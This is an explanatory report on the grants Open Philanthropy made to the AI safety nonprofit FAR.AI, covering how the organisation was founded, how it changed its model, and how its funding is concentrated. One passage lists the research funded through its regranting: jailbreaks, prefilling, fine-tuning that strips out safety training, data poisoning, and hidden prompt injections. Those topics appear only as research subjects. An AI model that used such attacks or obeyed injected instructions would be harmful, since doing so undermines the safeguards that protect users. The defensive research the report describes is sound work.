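# Open Philanthropy's general support grants to FAR.AI, and how Adam Gleave and others founded it

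## How FAR.AI was founded and what it set out to do

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its chief executive, the machine learning researcher Adam Gleave, announced it with three colleagues in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research ("alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to do what people intend). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has been one of its main backers. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and a separate foundation, Good Ventures, often pays them and publishes its own record of each. FAR.AI has received both general support grants from Open Philanthropy, which it can spend on any part of its charitable work, and grants earmarked for a named project, programme or expense. Open Philanthropy's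 *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records a $625,000 grant of the first kind.

### A grant for four engineers

The earliest funding was for specific projects and came before the organisation had its present name. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for work on misalignment in language models, where a model does something its makers did not intend. Ethan Perez, who was finishing a PhD at New York University, led the projects and planned to hire and supervise four engineers. The grant was for salaries and equipment. Its date comes from Open Philanthropy's description of a later grant for Perez's research, which says that grant followed its October 2021 support.

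Perez was also looking for interns to start in early 2022. In *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*, he offered $70 an hour for full-time remote work and expected each project to take four to eight months. He may have meant to pay the interns from this grant, since the timing and subject fit, but that is a guess. At that rate, $425,800 would have paid four people for about nine months, with nothing left for equipment, so the project was small and short.

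Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures name different recipients for what is almost certainly the same grant. Open Philanthropy lists the Fund for Alignment Research, which did not announce itself until the following July. Good Ventures lists the Language Model Safety Fund, with a grant of the same size for the same four engineers, described in almost identical words. Probably Open Philanthropy later updated the name on its own page and Good Ventures did not.

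A second funder's records are further evidence of a link between the Language Model Safety Fund and the Fund for Alignment Research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money to AI safety groups through recommendation rounds organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed $582,000 from Tallinn as general support for the Language Model Safety Fund, $340,000 of it awarded before the round had finished. The money was to go to a charity called Players Philanthropy Fund on the project's behalf, and the same charity was handling the Fund for Alignment Research's money that year. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), which covers the next round, doesn't list the Language Model Safety Fund but lists $524,000 from Tallinn as general support for the Fund for Alignment Research.

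Perez's advertisement also proposed teaching models from richer human feedback than simple scores, and looking for "inverse scaling", where a model gets worse at a task as it gets better at predicting text. When the Fund for Alignment Research introduced itself in July 2022, it cited early results on both topics, including a method for learning from feedback written in ordinary language and a public competition to find examples of inverse scaling.

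The Language Model Safety Fund was almost certainly an earlier form of FAR.AI, or at least a part of it. Perez's project may have changed its name when others joined, or it may have merged into something Gleave was already building. Either way, more than a year before it gave FAR.AI any general support, Open Philanthropy was paying for work that became part of the organisation.

### The announcement of July 2022

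Gleave posted the public announcement on 6 July 2022, according to *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)* (2022), an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The announcement presented four leaders: Perez, who had just finished his doctorate; Gleave and Scott Emmons, PhD candidates at the University of California, Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a PhD candidate at Columbia University.

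They had noticed that many academics and independent researchers in AI safety wanted more people to work with, but a doctoral student or a lone researcher has no human resources department, payroll or stream of applicants. Meanwhile, plenty of capable engineers wanted to enter the field but could not find a first job in it. An organisation that hired the engineers to work for the researchers would help with both problems, and the engineers would learn on the job.

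The new organisation was not yet a legal charity, so Players Philanthropy Fund, an established charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving money and signing contracts on its behalf. Players Philanthropy Fund offers this as a general service and is registered to raise money in every US state that requires registration. The arrangement let the founders start quickly, but it did not allow them to hire staff directly, according to *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement from the same month. Everyone worked as a contractor, and the new manager's job would include sending invoices to the sponsor.

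That ended within months. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it incorporated as an independent charity in October 2022. It could then take grants in its own name, and the recipient of Tallinn's second grant was already "FAR AI, Inc." Open Philanthropy awarded its first general support grant to FAR.AI two months after the incorporation.

### Who counts as a founder

FAR.AI now names two co-founders, Gleave and Karl Berzins, and only Gleave was among the four leaders of July 2022. Perez, whose grant paid for some of FAR.AI's earliest work, took a job elsewhere. FAR.AI's profile of him, *Ethan Perez*, describes him as a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic who "previously collaborated with FAR.AI". The likeliest explanation is that Gleave stayed to run the organisation and the title went to those who stayed. Roles were also loose at the start. The July job advertisement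 described the fund as "advised by" Emmons, Gleave and Perez, and left out Shi, although she was one of the researchers it supported.

Before joining FAR.AI, Karl Berzins was head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics and navigation company, and before that chief of staff at a software company in Berlin, according to *Karl Berzins*, his FAR.AI biography. The biography doesn't give a joining date, but he had probably not arrived by July 2022, when the fund was still seeking the first member of its operations team. By December 2023 he was chief operating officer. *FAR AI INC*, Lucido Data's extract from the charity's 2023 tax return, lists his pay for that year as $161,068, more than Gleave's $143,628. Pay that high suggests he worked there for most of the year. "Co-founder" therefore makes sense if the founding means building an independent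 charity, but less sense if it means the announcement. In 2025 FAR.AI advertised for a new operations chief to work with its "two co-founders", in a notice on the jobs site Rise. Berzins has since become president.

Gleave took his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and had earlier worked at Google DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, according to FAR.AI's biography of him, *Adam Gleave*. He was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund from February 2020 to January 2022, according to his profile on the funding site Manifund, also titled *Adam Gleave*. That fund makes grants to small projects and individuals, many of them in AI safety. Its *May 2021* (2021) report lists Gleave as one of three regular members and highlights, among other grants, $35,000 for an independent researcher. Reading such applications for two years may well have shown him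 how many people were working without an institution behind them.

Open Philanthropy had also supported Gleave and Perez as students, helping to fund the doctorates of both.

### A technical team as a service

The founders described their first model as "a technical team as a service". The fund recruited, trained and managed research engineers and communications specialists, and assigned them to the projects of a researcher who already had a track record and a research agenda. Engineers were to get contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour. They might build standard software for learning from human feedback, train language models, or search for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level.

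The researcher paid nothing because the fund covered the cost from its own general support. The fund planned to charge heavy users later, at cost. Partners could pay from an existing grant, or the fund would help them raise the money. Open Philanthropy did not make its first general support grant until five months later, so its unrestricted money cannot have covered these costs or got FAR.AI started. The most likely source is Tallinn's $582,000.

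The founders expected to support many of the same people as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a similar organisation that already helped university research groups with tasks that universities handle slowly. They said BERI provided "operations as a service", hiring people mainly when a partner asked for them. It worked mostly with whole labs, whereas the new fund would keep its own standing team and work mostly with individuals.

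Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* records a grant of $40,000 over three years, made to BERI in June 2022 so that Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, could develop a dataset. Bowman led the research, and BERI passed on the money. Perez's grant of October 2021 was similar, with a named researcher, a named subject and an organisation to hold the funds, but the Fund for Alignment Research wanted to become a different kind of organisation from BERI.

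The founders also meant the fund to be more opinionated than they considered BERI to be. If more researchers asked for help than the team could serve, the fund would choose those whose agendas it thought most promising. Because it would both employ the engineers and rank the research, it was already close to running a research programme.

In its first months, the fund largely served its own leaders, Gleave, Emmons, Perez and Shi, who were its four core partners. It also worked on a trial basis with several individual researchers and two outside labs, Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge. The founders said openly that they were testing the model, and that they had picked partners whose work excited them and whose needs differed enough to try it in a range of situations. They hoped to add more partners within three to six months.

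### From service to incubator

By December 2023 the service was no longer FAR.AI's main business. *What's New at FAR.AI*, an update from that month, introduces the organisation as "an AI safety research incubator and accelerator". This meant trying out a range of research directions, mostly with its own staff, and then putting more people and computing power behind the most promising ones. FAR.AI contrasted this with other safety labs, which in its view each bet on a single direction.

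FAR.AI wanted research agendas that were too large for one academic or independent researcher and that companies had no commercial reason to pursue. A study of whether superhuman game-playing systems can be tricked fits both criteria, because it takes engineers and a good deal of computing and has no obvious buyer. The three areas FAR.AI had settled on were robustness (whether systems hold up against deliberate attack), value alignment (how systems can learn what people want) and model evaluation. The examples include training from language feedback and inverse scaling, so Perez's original projects were still included after the change of organizational model.

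FAR.AI wrote that it would have liked to cultivate more research agendas but that its researchers and engineers had limited time. By then it supported other groups mainly through a shared office in Berkeley and through workshops, which took far less of its engineers' time.

It is unclear when the switch happened. Open Philanthropy's entry for the December 2022 grant already describes FAR AI as an organisation that works to "incubate and accelerate" research agendas, which would put the change within half a year of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy may have written the entry well after it awarded the grant.

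The new model changed the kind of funding that suited FAR.AI. An earmarked grant requires someone to name the project in advance. An incubator needs at least some unrestricted funds because it expects to drop some projects and find others that nobody had thought of when the grant was written. This gives general support a clear use, though it doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy reasoned the same way.

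### The model in 2026

FAR.AI has since shifted its attention towards getting research used. Its older mission statement already partly reflected this change. According to *FAR AI, Inc*, the Charity Navigator profile that the charity manages itself, it works on agendas "not yet ready for commercialization by industry". This is a softer test than the one of December 2023, because research that is not ready yet may still reach companies' products, while research they have no interest in may never do so.

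*FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, FAR.AI's 2026 description of itself, sets out a pipeline from research to adoption. In-house researchers look for new solutions to a technical problem, and FAR.AI uses events and grants to draw other researchers to the idea. It then builds prototypes of the wider field's best work at close to the scale of the most advanced models. To get the results adopted, it tests models for developers before release, consults for them, and trains government staff. It also publishes evaluations that rank models by safety, to give companies a reason to care about their scores.

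In 2022, FAR.AI's clients were researchers who paid nothing. Its clients now include the companies that build the leading models. FAR.AI charges these companies market rates where practical, because it does not want charitable money to subsidise private firms. It may still work for free for governments, standards bodies and like-minded nonprofits.

FAR.AI ranks companies' models and also takes fees from those companies, which raises concerns about its independence. Its published policy limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual total. It keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. FAR.AI acknowledges that this protection is incomplete, because it signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot discuss what it found when testing a model before release. It refuses any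 agreement that would limit its comments on models already available to the public.

Because of the cap, FAR.AI must get at least 90% of its income from sources other than consulting for AI companies, and it says it relies on philanthropy.

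## The three general support grants and the reasons given for them

FAR.AI depends on philanthropic money, some of which is not tied to a specific project. Open Philanthropy made three of these general support grants to FAR.AI between December 2022 and April 2024, totaling $3,245,000.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $625,000 | Not stated | Potential risks from advanced AI |
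| July 2023 | $460,000 | Not stated | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | Three years | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |

The April 2024 grant is larger than the earlier two mainly because it covers a longer period. It averages $720,000 a year. If each of the two earlier grants covered the months until the next one, FAR.AI received $1,085,000 for sixteen months, or about $814,000 a year. On that assumption, its unrestricted income from Open Philanthropy fell slightly in 2024, but it gained a longer commitment. At the salaries FAR.AI paid Gleave and Berzins in 2023, $720,000 would cover fewer than five people, before payroll taxes and benefits.

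The $2,160,000 is also a revised figure. According to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, the amount changed in July 2025, but the foundation doesn't say what it was before, why it changed, or whether the three-year term changed too. An increase seems more likely than a cut, because Open Philanthropy was giving FAR.AI much larger grants that year, though it may have reduced the old grant to avoid paying twice for the same costs. So the two organisations may not have agreed on $720,000 a year in April 2024.

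These were ordinary sums for Open Philanthropy. It also lists general support of $2,178,700 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and $828,049 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The list doesn't include the grants' durations, so only the totals can be compared.

### One sentence of explanation

For the December 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that FAR.AI works to "incubate and accelerate research agendas" to ensure that AI systems are "more trustworthy and beneficial to society". It used the same sentence for the April 2024 grant. For the July 2023 grant, Good Ventures notes only the focus area and that the grant followed support from March 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, that support included $280,000 for FAR Labs, FAR.AI's shared office.

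The sentence describes what FAR.AI does, so readers have to infer that Open Philanthropy thought the work valuable and FAR.AI good at it. The wording may not be Open Philanthropy's own. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a general support grant of $1,858,000 to FAR.AI. It described FAR.AI's mission as ensuring that AI systems are "trustworthy and beneficial to society". Open Philanthropy used the same phrase, probably because both funders took it from FAR.AI.

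The Future of Life Institute did say why FAR.AI was needed, explaining that some projects are too large for academics or unprofitable for companies. FAR.AI gave much the same reason itself, but it at least identifies a gap that the money might fill.

Open Philanthropy didn't say publicly why it chose $625,000 in 2022, whether it had considered giving the money to another group, or what FAR.AI would have to achieve to get more. Its staff were presumably satisfied with something, since it gave general support twice more, but outsiders can't check what. These omissions matter most for the April 2024 grant, in which Open Philanthropy committed three years of funding to an organisation that had announced itself less than two years before.

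### The change of focus area

Open Philanthropy placed the first two general support grants under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, and the April 2024 grant under global catastrophic risks capacity building, which includes efforts to bring more people into work on such risks. The change could mean that Open Philanthropy had come to see FAR.AI as a field-building group rather than mainly a research group.

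There is some evidence for this. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records a grant of $1,800,000 over two years for FAR Futures, a programme of events and outreach, with the same award date and focus area. The same staff may well have considered both grants together.

But the labels are a poor guide to what the funder thought. Open Philanthropy put its 2023 grant for FAR Labs under AI risk, whereas its 2024 grant fell under capacity building, according to Good Ventures. The office had the same purpose both times. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's database lists a $3,200,000 grant to Constellation, a research centre, under capacity building, while its *Constellation — General Support* assigns a grant of the same name and size to AI risk.

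The change of label did not last. In June 2024, two months after the general support grant, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI a much larger grant under AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of a funder's record, shows another in September 2025. The label probably reflects which team or budget handled the money, since Open Philanthropy still described FAR.AI's work in terms of research agendas in April 2024.

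### Why the entries are so short

FAR.AI's entries are no shorter than those of similar organisations. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* covers $1,250,000 over two years for another AI safety group, and it also has one sentence on the group's work and one on the focus area. That grant came to $625,000 a year, the same amount as the grant FAR.AI received a month later. If Open Philanthropy meant FAR.AI's grant to last one year, the two groups got the same annual support, though this may be chance.

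Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth account of most of its grants. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky then announced a change of policy in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). He distinguished between discussing one's reasoning in public and explaining every decision fully enough for outsiders to assess it. He argued that the fuller standard suited GiveWell because GiveWell exists to recommend charities to the public, and its openness is a reason to trust the recommendations. He no longer thought it suited Open Philanthropy, whose main aim was to give money away well.

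Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* gives two practical reasons. Clear write-ups take staff time, and a grantee may be uncomfortable with what the funder would want to publish. Open Philanthropy also wanted to be able to stay quiet about a grant without its silence seeming unusual. Making short entries common achieves this, but outsiders then can't tell whether an entry is short to save staff time or because it leaves out a serious doubt.

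The FAR.AI entries are consistent with the database's rules, which don't require reasons for a grant. According to *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy publishes almost all its grants. The investigator, the staff member responsible for the grant, approves the wording and may also send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggests corrections. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving still commits to publishing the vast majority of grants, typically within a few months.

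Open Philanthropy itself has made the best objections to writing so little. It based its policy of openness on the complaint that philanthropists make important decisions in private, so outsiders can't learn from them or criticise them. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky argued that foundations are unusually free to speak candidly because they answer to so few people, and that it is a shame they don't. But he had also come to believe that public discussion had fewer benefits and greater drawbacks than he once thought.

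Saving staff time is a reasonable excuse for saying little about a $20,000 workshop grant, but a weaker one for a $2,160,000 grant, since a paragraph on what the money should achieve might take an hour or two to write. The grantee's discomfort is harder to dismiss, because a young organisation could lose recruits or other donors if a major funder published its doubts. Still, Open Philanthropy could have published what it hoped FAR.AI would achieve without publishing those doubts.

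### Open Philanthropy's earlier support for Gleave

Open Philanthropy helped fund Gleave's doctorate before it backed his organisation. It does not mention this in its entries for the three general support grants, where it names no one, including the investigators.

Open Philanthropy has mentioned such a connection elsewhere. In the entry for a $100,000 grant to FAR.AI, it calls the project's leader, Alex Tamkin, an "Open Philanthropy AI Fellow". Tamkin was to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. But when Open Philanthropy described its $425,800 grant for Perez's projects, it named Perez without mentioning that it had supported him as a student. It doesn't seem to have had a fixed rule about disclosing such connections, and it may have mentioned Tamkin's fellowship more as a credential than as a disclosure.

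None of this suggests misconduct. Paying for part of someone's doctorate gives a funder no financial stake in what that person does next, and funders support promising students partly in the hope of backing their later work. Open Philanthropy had a chance to form a view of Gleave well before December 2022, which may explain better than the published sentence why it trusted a two-month-old charity with unrestricted money. A personal tie between Gleave and the investigator would be more serious, but the entries contain no information on whether one existed.

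### Unrestricted money from other funders

FAR.AI had received money without conditions before Open Philanthropy gave it any. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're Hiring!)* mentions general support without naming the source. It was probably Tallinn's $582,000, since at least the $340,000 he gave early could have arrived by then. His second grant brought his total for 2022 to $1,106,000. Together, he and the Future of Life Institute had committed $2,964,000 in general support by the end of July 2023, compared with $1,085,000 from Open Philanthropy. For about its first year as an independent charity, FAR.AI therefore depended more on other funders for its freedom to choose its own projects.

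Tallinn's later gifts are harder to add up. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 he awarded FAR.AI $200,000 plus $719,000 in matching pledge funding through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Matching money normally depends on what other donors give, so the total may be less than $919,000. FAR.AI lists the fund among its main supporters for that year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

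Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* also lists general support of $1.1 million and $2 million in January 2023 and $464,000 in July 2023, as well as $383,000 in 2024 with no stated purpose. The list doesn't identify the funders, and some entries may repeat grants already counted. The $1.1 million matches the sum of Tallinn's two 2022 awards, rounded to the nearest hundred thousand. The $464,000 has the same month and purpose as Open Philanthropy's $460,000, and the same rounded amount as its August 2022 grant for work on language models. These could still be separate awards, but adding them to the total without a record from the funder would be a mistake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own lists for 2022 support only the $1,106,000 figure.

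### Whether general support suits a young incubator

The main argument for general support is that it lets an incubator drop a failing research agenda. With an earmarked grant, FAR.AI would have to ask the funder for permission to change course, or finish a project that nobody believed in. General support also pays for recruitment, accounts and legal advice, which every project needs and few project grants cover fully. FAR.AI especially needed these in December 2022, when it had just left its fiscal sponsor and had to run its own affairs. A three-year grant also makes it easier to offer someone a permanent job, because part of the salary is secure.

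This fits Open Philanthropy's "hits-based" approach to giving, in which it expects a small number of enormous successes to produce much of its impact and make up for many failures. An incubator makes the same bet with research agendas. A funder who accepts the argument should worry mainly about whether Gleave and his colleagues can recognise a good agenda early and move people onto it, and not much about whether any one agenda fails.

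General support is therefore largely a bet on the people in charge. Karnofsky (2015) asked in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3* whether a grantmaker should focus most on the strategy, the leadership or something else. For FAR.AI, the leadership had to matter a lot, because the organisation changed its model within about a year and a half of announcing itself.

This argument makes the grants too hard to fault. If most agendas are expected to fail, a run of failures doesn't show that the funder chose badly, and an incubator could keep getting funded for years because it seems promising. Earmarked grants are easier to check. If Open Philanthropy pays for a workshop, it can find out whether the workshop took place and who came.

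It is also hard to trace what general support funded. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute all paid into the same budget, so when FAR.AI published a paper in 2023, there may have been no fact about whose money paid for it. Earmarking only partly solves this, because a grant for an office frees unrestricted money that would otherwise have gone on rent.

Private reporting can make up for some of the lost accountability. FAR.AI tells prospective donors in *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone* that it can provide detailed reports on how it uses their money. Open Philanthropy may therefore know far more about its grants than it has published, but others can't use that unpublished information to judge the grants.

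For the 2022 and 2023 grants, the case for flexibility is stronger than the case against it. The sums were modest, and Open Philanthropy could have declined to give more if FAR.AI disappointed it. Open Philanthropy gave up some of that control with the April 2024 grant, although by then it had more than a year of FAR.AI's work to judge by. It also kept a large part of its support tied to particular purposes. FAR Futures alone was to receive an average of $900,000 a year, compared with the $720,000 a year that FAR.AI could spend as it liked.

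## The larger grants for named purposes

Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI much more for named purposes than for general support. The table lists both kinds of grant from October 2021 to September 2025, with the latest recorded amount for each. Where it shows only a year or part of a year, the exact month is uncertain.

| Award date | Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Language model research led by Ethan Perez | $425,800 | – |
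| August 2022 | Language model research led by Perez | $463,693 | 18 months |
| December 2022 | General support | $625,000 | – |
| Early 2023 | Alex Tamkin's alternative to the transformer | $100,000 | – |
| March 2023 | FAR Labs office | $280,000 | – |
| 2023 | Inverse Scaling Prize | $49,500 | – |
| July 2023 | General support | $460,000 | – |
| Late 2023 | Alignment workshop | $166,500 | – |
| Early 2024 | Research projects mentored by Perez | $645,750 | – |
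| April 2024 | General support | $2,160,000 | Three years |
| April 2024 | FAR Futures events and outreach | $1,800,000 | Two years |
| 2024 | FAR Labs office | $1,700,000 | Three years |
| June 2024 | Regranting | $12,000,000 | – |
| July 2024 | Research projects mentored by Perez | $680,000 | – |
| 2025 | Communications and outreach | $2,420,253 | Two years |
| 2025 | FAR Futures events and outreach | $6,650,000 | – |
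| September 2025 | Research staff, fellowships and a governance team | $28,675,000 | Three years |
| **Total** | | **$59,301,496** | |

The table probably leaves out at least one grant. Good Ventures says the workshop grant followed support from August 2023, and none of the other grants seems to have that date. Unless the missing grant was large, it would barely change the total; another $100,000 would add less than 0.2%.

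### Research, office space and events

Four of the grants, totaling $2,215,243, went to projects that Perez led or mentored. He led the research under the first two. The later two covered research expenses for independent researchers he mentored, according to Open Philanthropy. Perez works at Anthropic, not FAR.AI, so FAR.AI may have administered this work more than directed it.

Computing was probably a large part of those expenses. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a summary of US tax filings, lists a 2023 grant of $400,100 to FAR.AI from another charity, Manifold for Charity, for Perez's "compute and other expenses". Open Philanthropy also made two smaller research grants, one for Tamkin's project and one for the Inverse Scaling Prize.

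FAR Labs, the shared office in Berkeley, received $280,000 and then $1,700,000 over three years (about $567,000 a year). Funding for events grew faster, starting with $166,500 for a two-day workshop just before NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference that many of the likely guests would have attended anyway. Open Philanthropy then gave FAR Futures $1,800,000 over two years, and $6,650,000 more in 2025. Open Philanthropy says the programme aims to help build and coordinate research and governance in AI safety. FAR.AI plans to hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two, including in Asia and the Global South, and to add hackathons and smaller technical workshops.

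A separate grant of $2,420,253 over two years pays for FAR.AI to expand its communications and outreach, according to Good Ventures. That is about $1.2 million a year, well above the $720,000 a year of general support.

Apart from the regranting money and the September 2025 grant, Open Philanthropy earmarked $13.0 million for the office, events and communications, and only $2.4 million for research projects. FAR.AI's own research team must therefore have relied heavily on general support and other funders until late 2025.

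### The $12 million for other researchers

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12,000,000 to pass on as grants for technical AI safety research. Longterm Wiki reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of the grant, and FAR.AI confirms the amount in *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*. Open Philanthropy's other grants to FAR.AI from 2021 to 2024 total less than this, at about $9.6 million.

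FAR.AI names four recipients:

- Nicholas Tomlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, is looking for ways to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, such as those that play chess and Go. He uses "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker system helps to train a stronger one.
- Wenbo Guo, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is building automated tests of language models. These cover attacks during training and after it, and use AI agents to write the hostile prompts.
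- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, works on making safety training harder to undo. The attacks he studies include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules), prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it) and further training on harmful material.
- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, studies how superhuman systems fail. His project covers corrupted training data, copying a model without permission, and instructions hidden in the text a model reads, as well as checks on whether a model's answers are consistent.

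FAR.AI doesn't say how much each project received. An equal split of the $12 million would give each of the four $3 million, which seems too much for projects of this kind, so FAR.AI had probably either not spent all the money or not listed all the grants.

All four projects are close to FAR.AI's own work on robustness, perhaps because FAR.AI knows this area best and can judge proposals in it well. The selection process could also narrow the field, because FAR.AI considered only researchers nominated by established experts. It said it did this because it had limited capacity to evaluate applications, and that it planned to invite public proposals soon.

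*Research Lead* (2026), a job advertisement FAR.AI was running by April 2026, says the person hired can direct "millions of dollars in grants" to outside researchers who extend the lead's agenda. This could speed up a promising line of work, since the lead wouldn't have to hire everyone needed for it. It is less useful to a researcher who thinks FAR.AI's agenda is mistaken.

### Why the database totals change

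Open Philanthropy first recorded the July 2024 grant for projects under Perez's mentorship as $2,400,000. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* has the same description but lists $680,000, with a note that the amount changed in September 2025. The award date stayed the same. A total of the grants calculated before the change would therefore be $1,720,000 higher.

The note gives no reason for the cut. The projects may have cost less than expected, or Perez may have moved them elsewhere. Open Philanthropy may also have shifted some of the costs into its largest grant to FAR.AI, which it made that same month.

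Tax filings suggest that FAR.AI received close to the lower figure. Grantable lists a 2025 payment of $676,180 from Good Ventures to advance public knowledge of AI alignment and safety. That is $3,820 less than the revised grant, although the payment could have been for something else.

The April 2024 general support grant also changed in July 2025. The database therefore shows the funder's current figure for each grant, which may differ from what the funder promised at the time. A total needs a date because comparing an old total with a new one can make it look as if funding rose or fell when only the records changed.

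### The September 2025 grant

The September 2025 grant is $28,675,000 over three years, 48% of the total in the table. It averages about $9.6 million a year, thirteen times the general support. It funds research staff, fellowships and a team working on AI governance.

In practice, this is close to general support, because salaries are usually a research organisation's main cost and "research staff" doesn't tie the money to any one research agenda. If Gleave decided that a line of work was failing, he could presumably move people to another without asking for a new grant, which is especially important for an incubator.

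The grant has limits that general support would not. FAR.AI presumably can't spend it on a larger office or more events, and would need Open Philanthropy's agreement to close the governance team and hire engineers with the money. These limits would matter most if FAR.AI changed its whole model again, as it did between 2022 and 2023. They also let Open Philanthropy check whether the fellowships ran and whether the governance team exists, though the quality of the research is as hard to judge as it would be under general support.

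How much of Open Philanthropy's money was flexible therefore depends on how one counts this grant. The three grants labelled general support total $3,245,000.

| What the share measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General support, out of all grants | $3,245,000 ÷ $59,301,496 | 5.5% |
| The same, without the regranting money | $3,245,000 ÷ $47,301,496 | 6.9% |
| The same, for grants up to the end of 2024 only | $3,245,000 ÷ $9,556,243 | 34% |
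| General support plus the September 2025 grant, without the regranting money | $31,920,000 ÷ $47,301,496 | 67% |

The 6.9% figure reflects how Open Philanthropy funded FAR.AI's own activities better than 5.5% does, because it excludes the regranting money, which FAR.AI was always going to give away. But it makes Open Philanthropy look more controlling than it was. Up to the end of 2024, about a third of the money for FAR.AI's own activities was unrestricted. The share then fell because the new grants had named purposes, though the purpose of the largest was very broad.

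### The "diverse group" of funders

In January 2026 FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. The announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy); Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University; and the AI Safety Fund, managed by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The announcement doesn't specify how much each gave or which awards are included in the total.

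Open Philanthropy's three 2025 awards total $37,745,253, already well over $30 million. FAR.AI either left out some of this money or described the total very conservatively. It may have counted only the part due within a certain period, or assigned one of the awards to another year.

It may instead have counted only the September grant from Open Philanthropy, along with money from its other supporters. Longterm Wiki lists $919,000 from one of them, Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including matching money. Another, the AI Safety Fund, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, including FAR.AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If FAR.AI received an average share, about $455,000, these two amounts and the September grant would total $30.05 million, 95% of it from Open Philanthropy.

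The match may be a coincidence, and it leaves out whatever Schmidt Sciences and the Georgetown think tank gave. But even if the total was as high as $35 million, the September grant alone would be 82% of it. The other funders could have supplied most of the money only if FAR.AI counted only a small part of that grant toward the total.

FAR.AI's plans for the money also suggest that it came from Open Philanthropy. The announcement lists a larger research team, a technical governance division, fellowships and internships, and more events. The September grant covers the first three almost exactly, and FAR Futures had its own grant for events. Open Philanthropy had already agreed to pay for every item on the list, though other funders may have added to these budgets.

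The five supporters also overlap somewhat, since Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both helped fund the AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The word "diverse" fairly describes the list of names but is misleading about where most of the money came from.

### Dependence on one funder

The published amounts suggest that FAR.AI's funding isn't very diversified, although FAR.AI says that it is, and that this protects its independence and helps it survive changes in the funding environment. Diversified funding would have those benefits, because an organisation with one dominant funder may avoid work that the funder would dislike, even if the funder never asks it to, and would have to shrink quickly if the funder lost interest.

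Tax filings support FAR.AI's account less than they first appear to, because the two largest funders listed are charities that hold money for other donors, who recommend where it should go. Grantable counts 14 funders and $31.5 million for 2022 to 2025, including $14.6 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $10.8 million from Silicon Valley Community Foundation. National Philanthropic Trust's payment of $14,420,253 in 2025 exactly equals the sum of Open Philanthropy's grants for regranting and communications. Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payment of $625,000 in 2022 is the same size as Open Philanthropy's first general support grant.

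These payments and the $1.4 million that came directly from Good Ventures add up to $16.4 million, or 52% of the total. This money almost certainly followed Open Philanthropy's recommendations. If all of Silicon Valley Community Foundation's money did too, the share would be 85%. The true share is probably between the two, and it will rise as the September 2025 grant appears in the filings.

The main amounts published for other funders are much smaller:

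| Funder | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2022 | $1,106,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $1,858,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | 2023 | $400,100 |
| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | 2024 | $300,000 |
| Foresight Institute | 2024 | $107,110 |
| John and Daria Barry Foundation | 2025 | $100,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, including matching money | 2025 | $919,000 |

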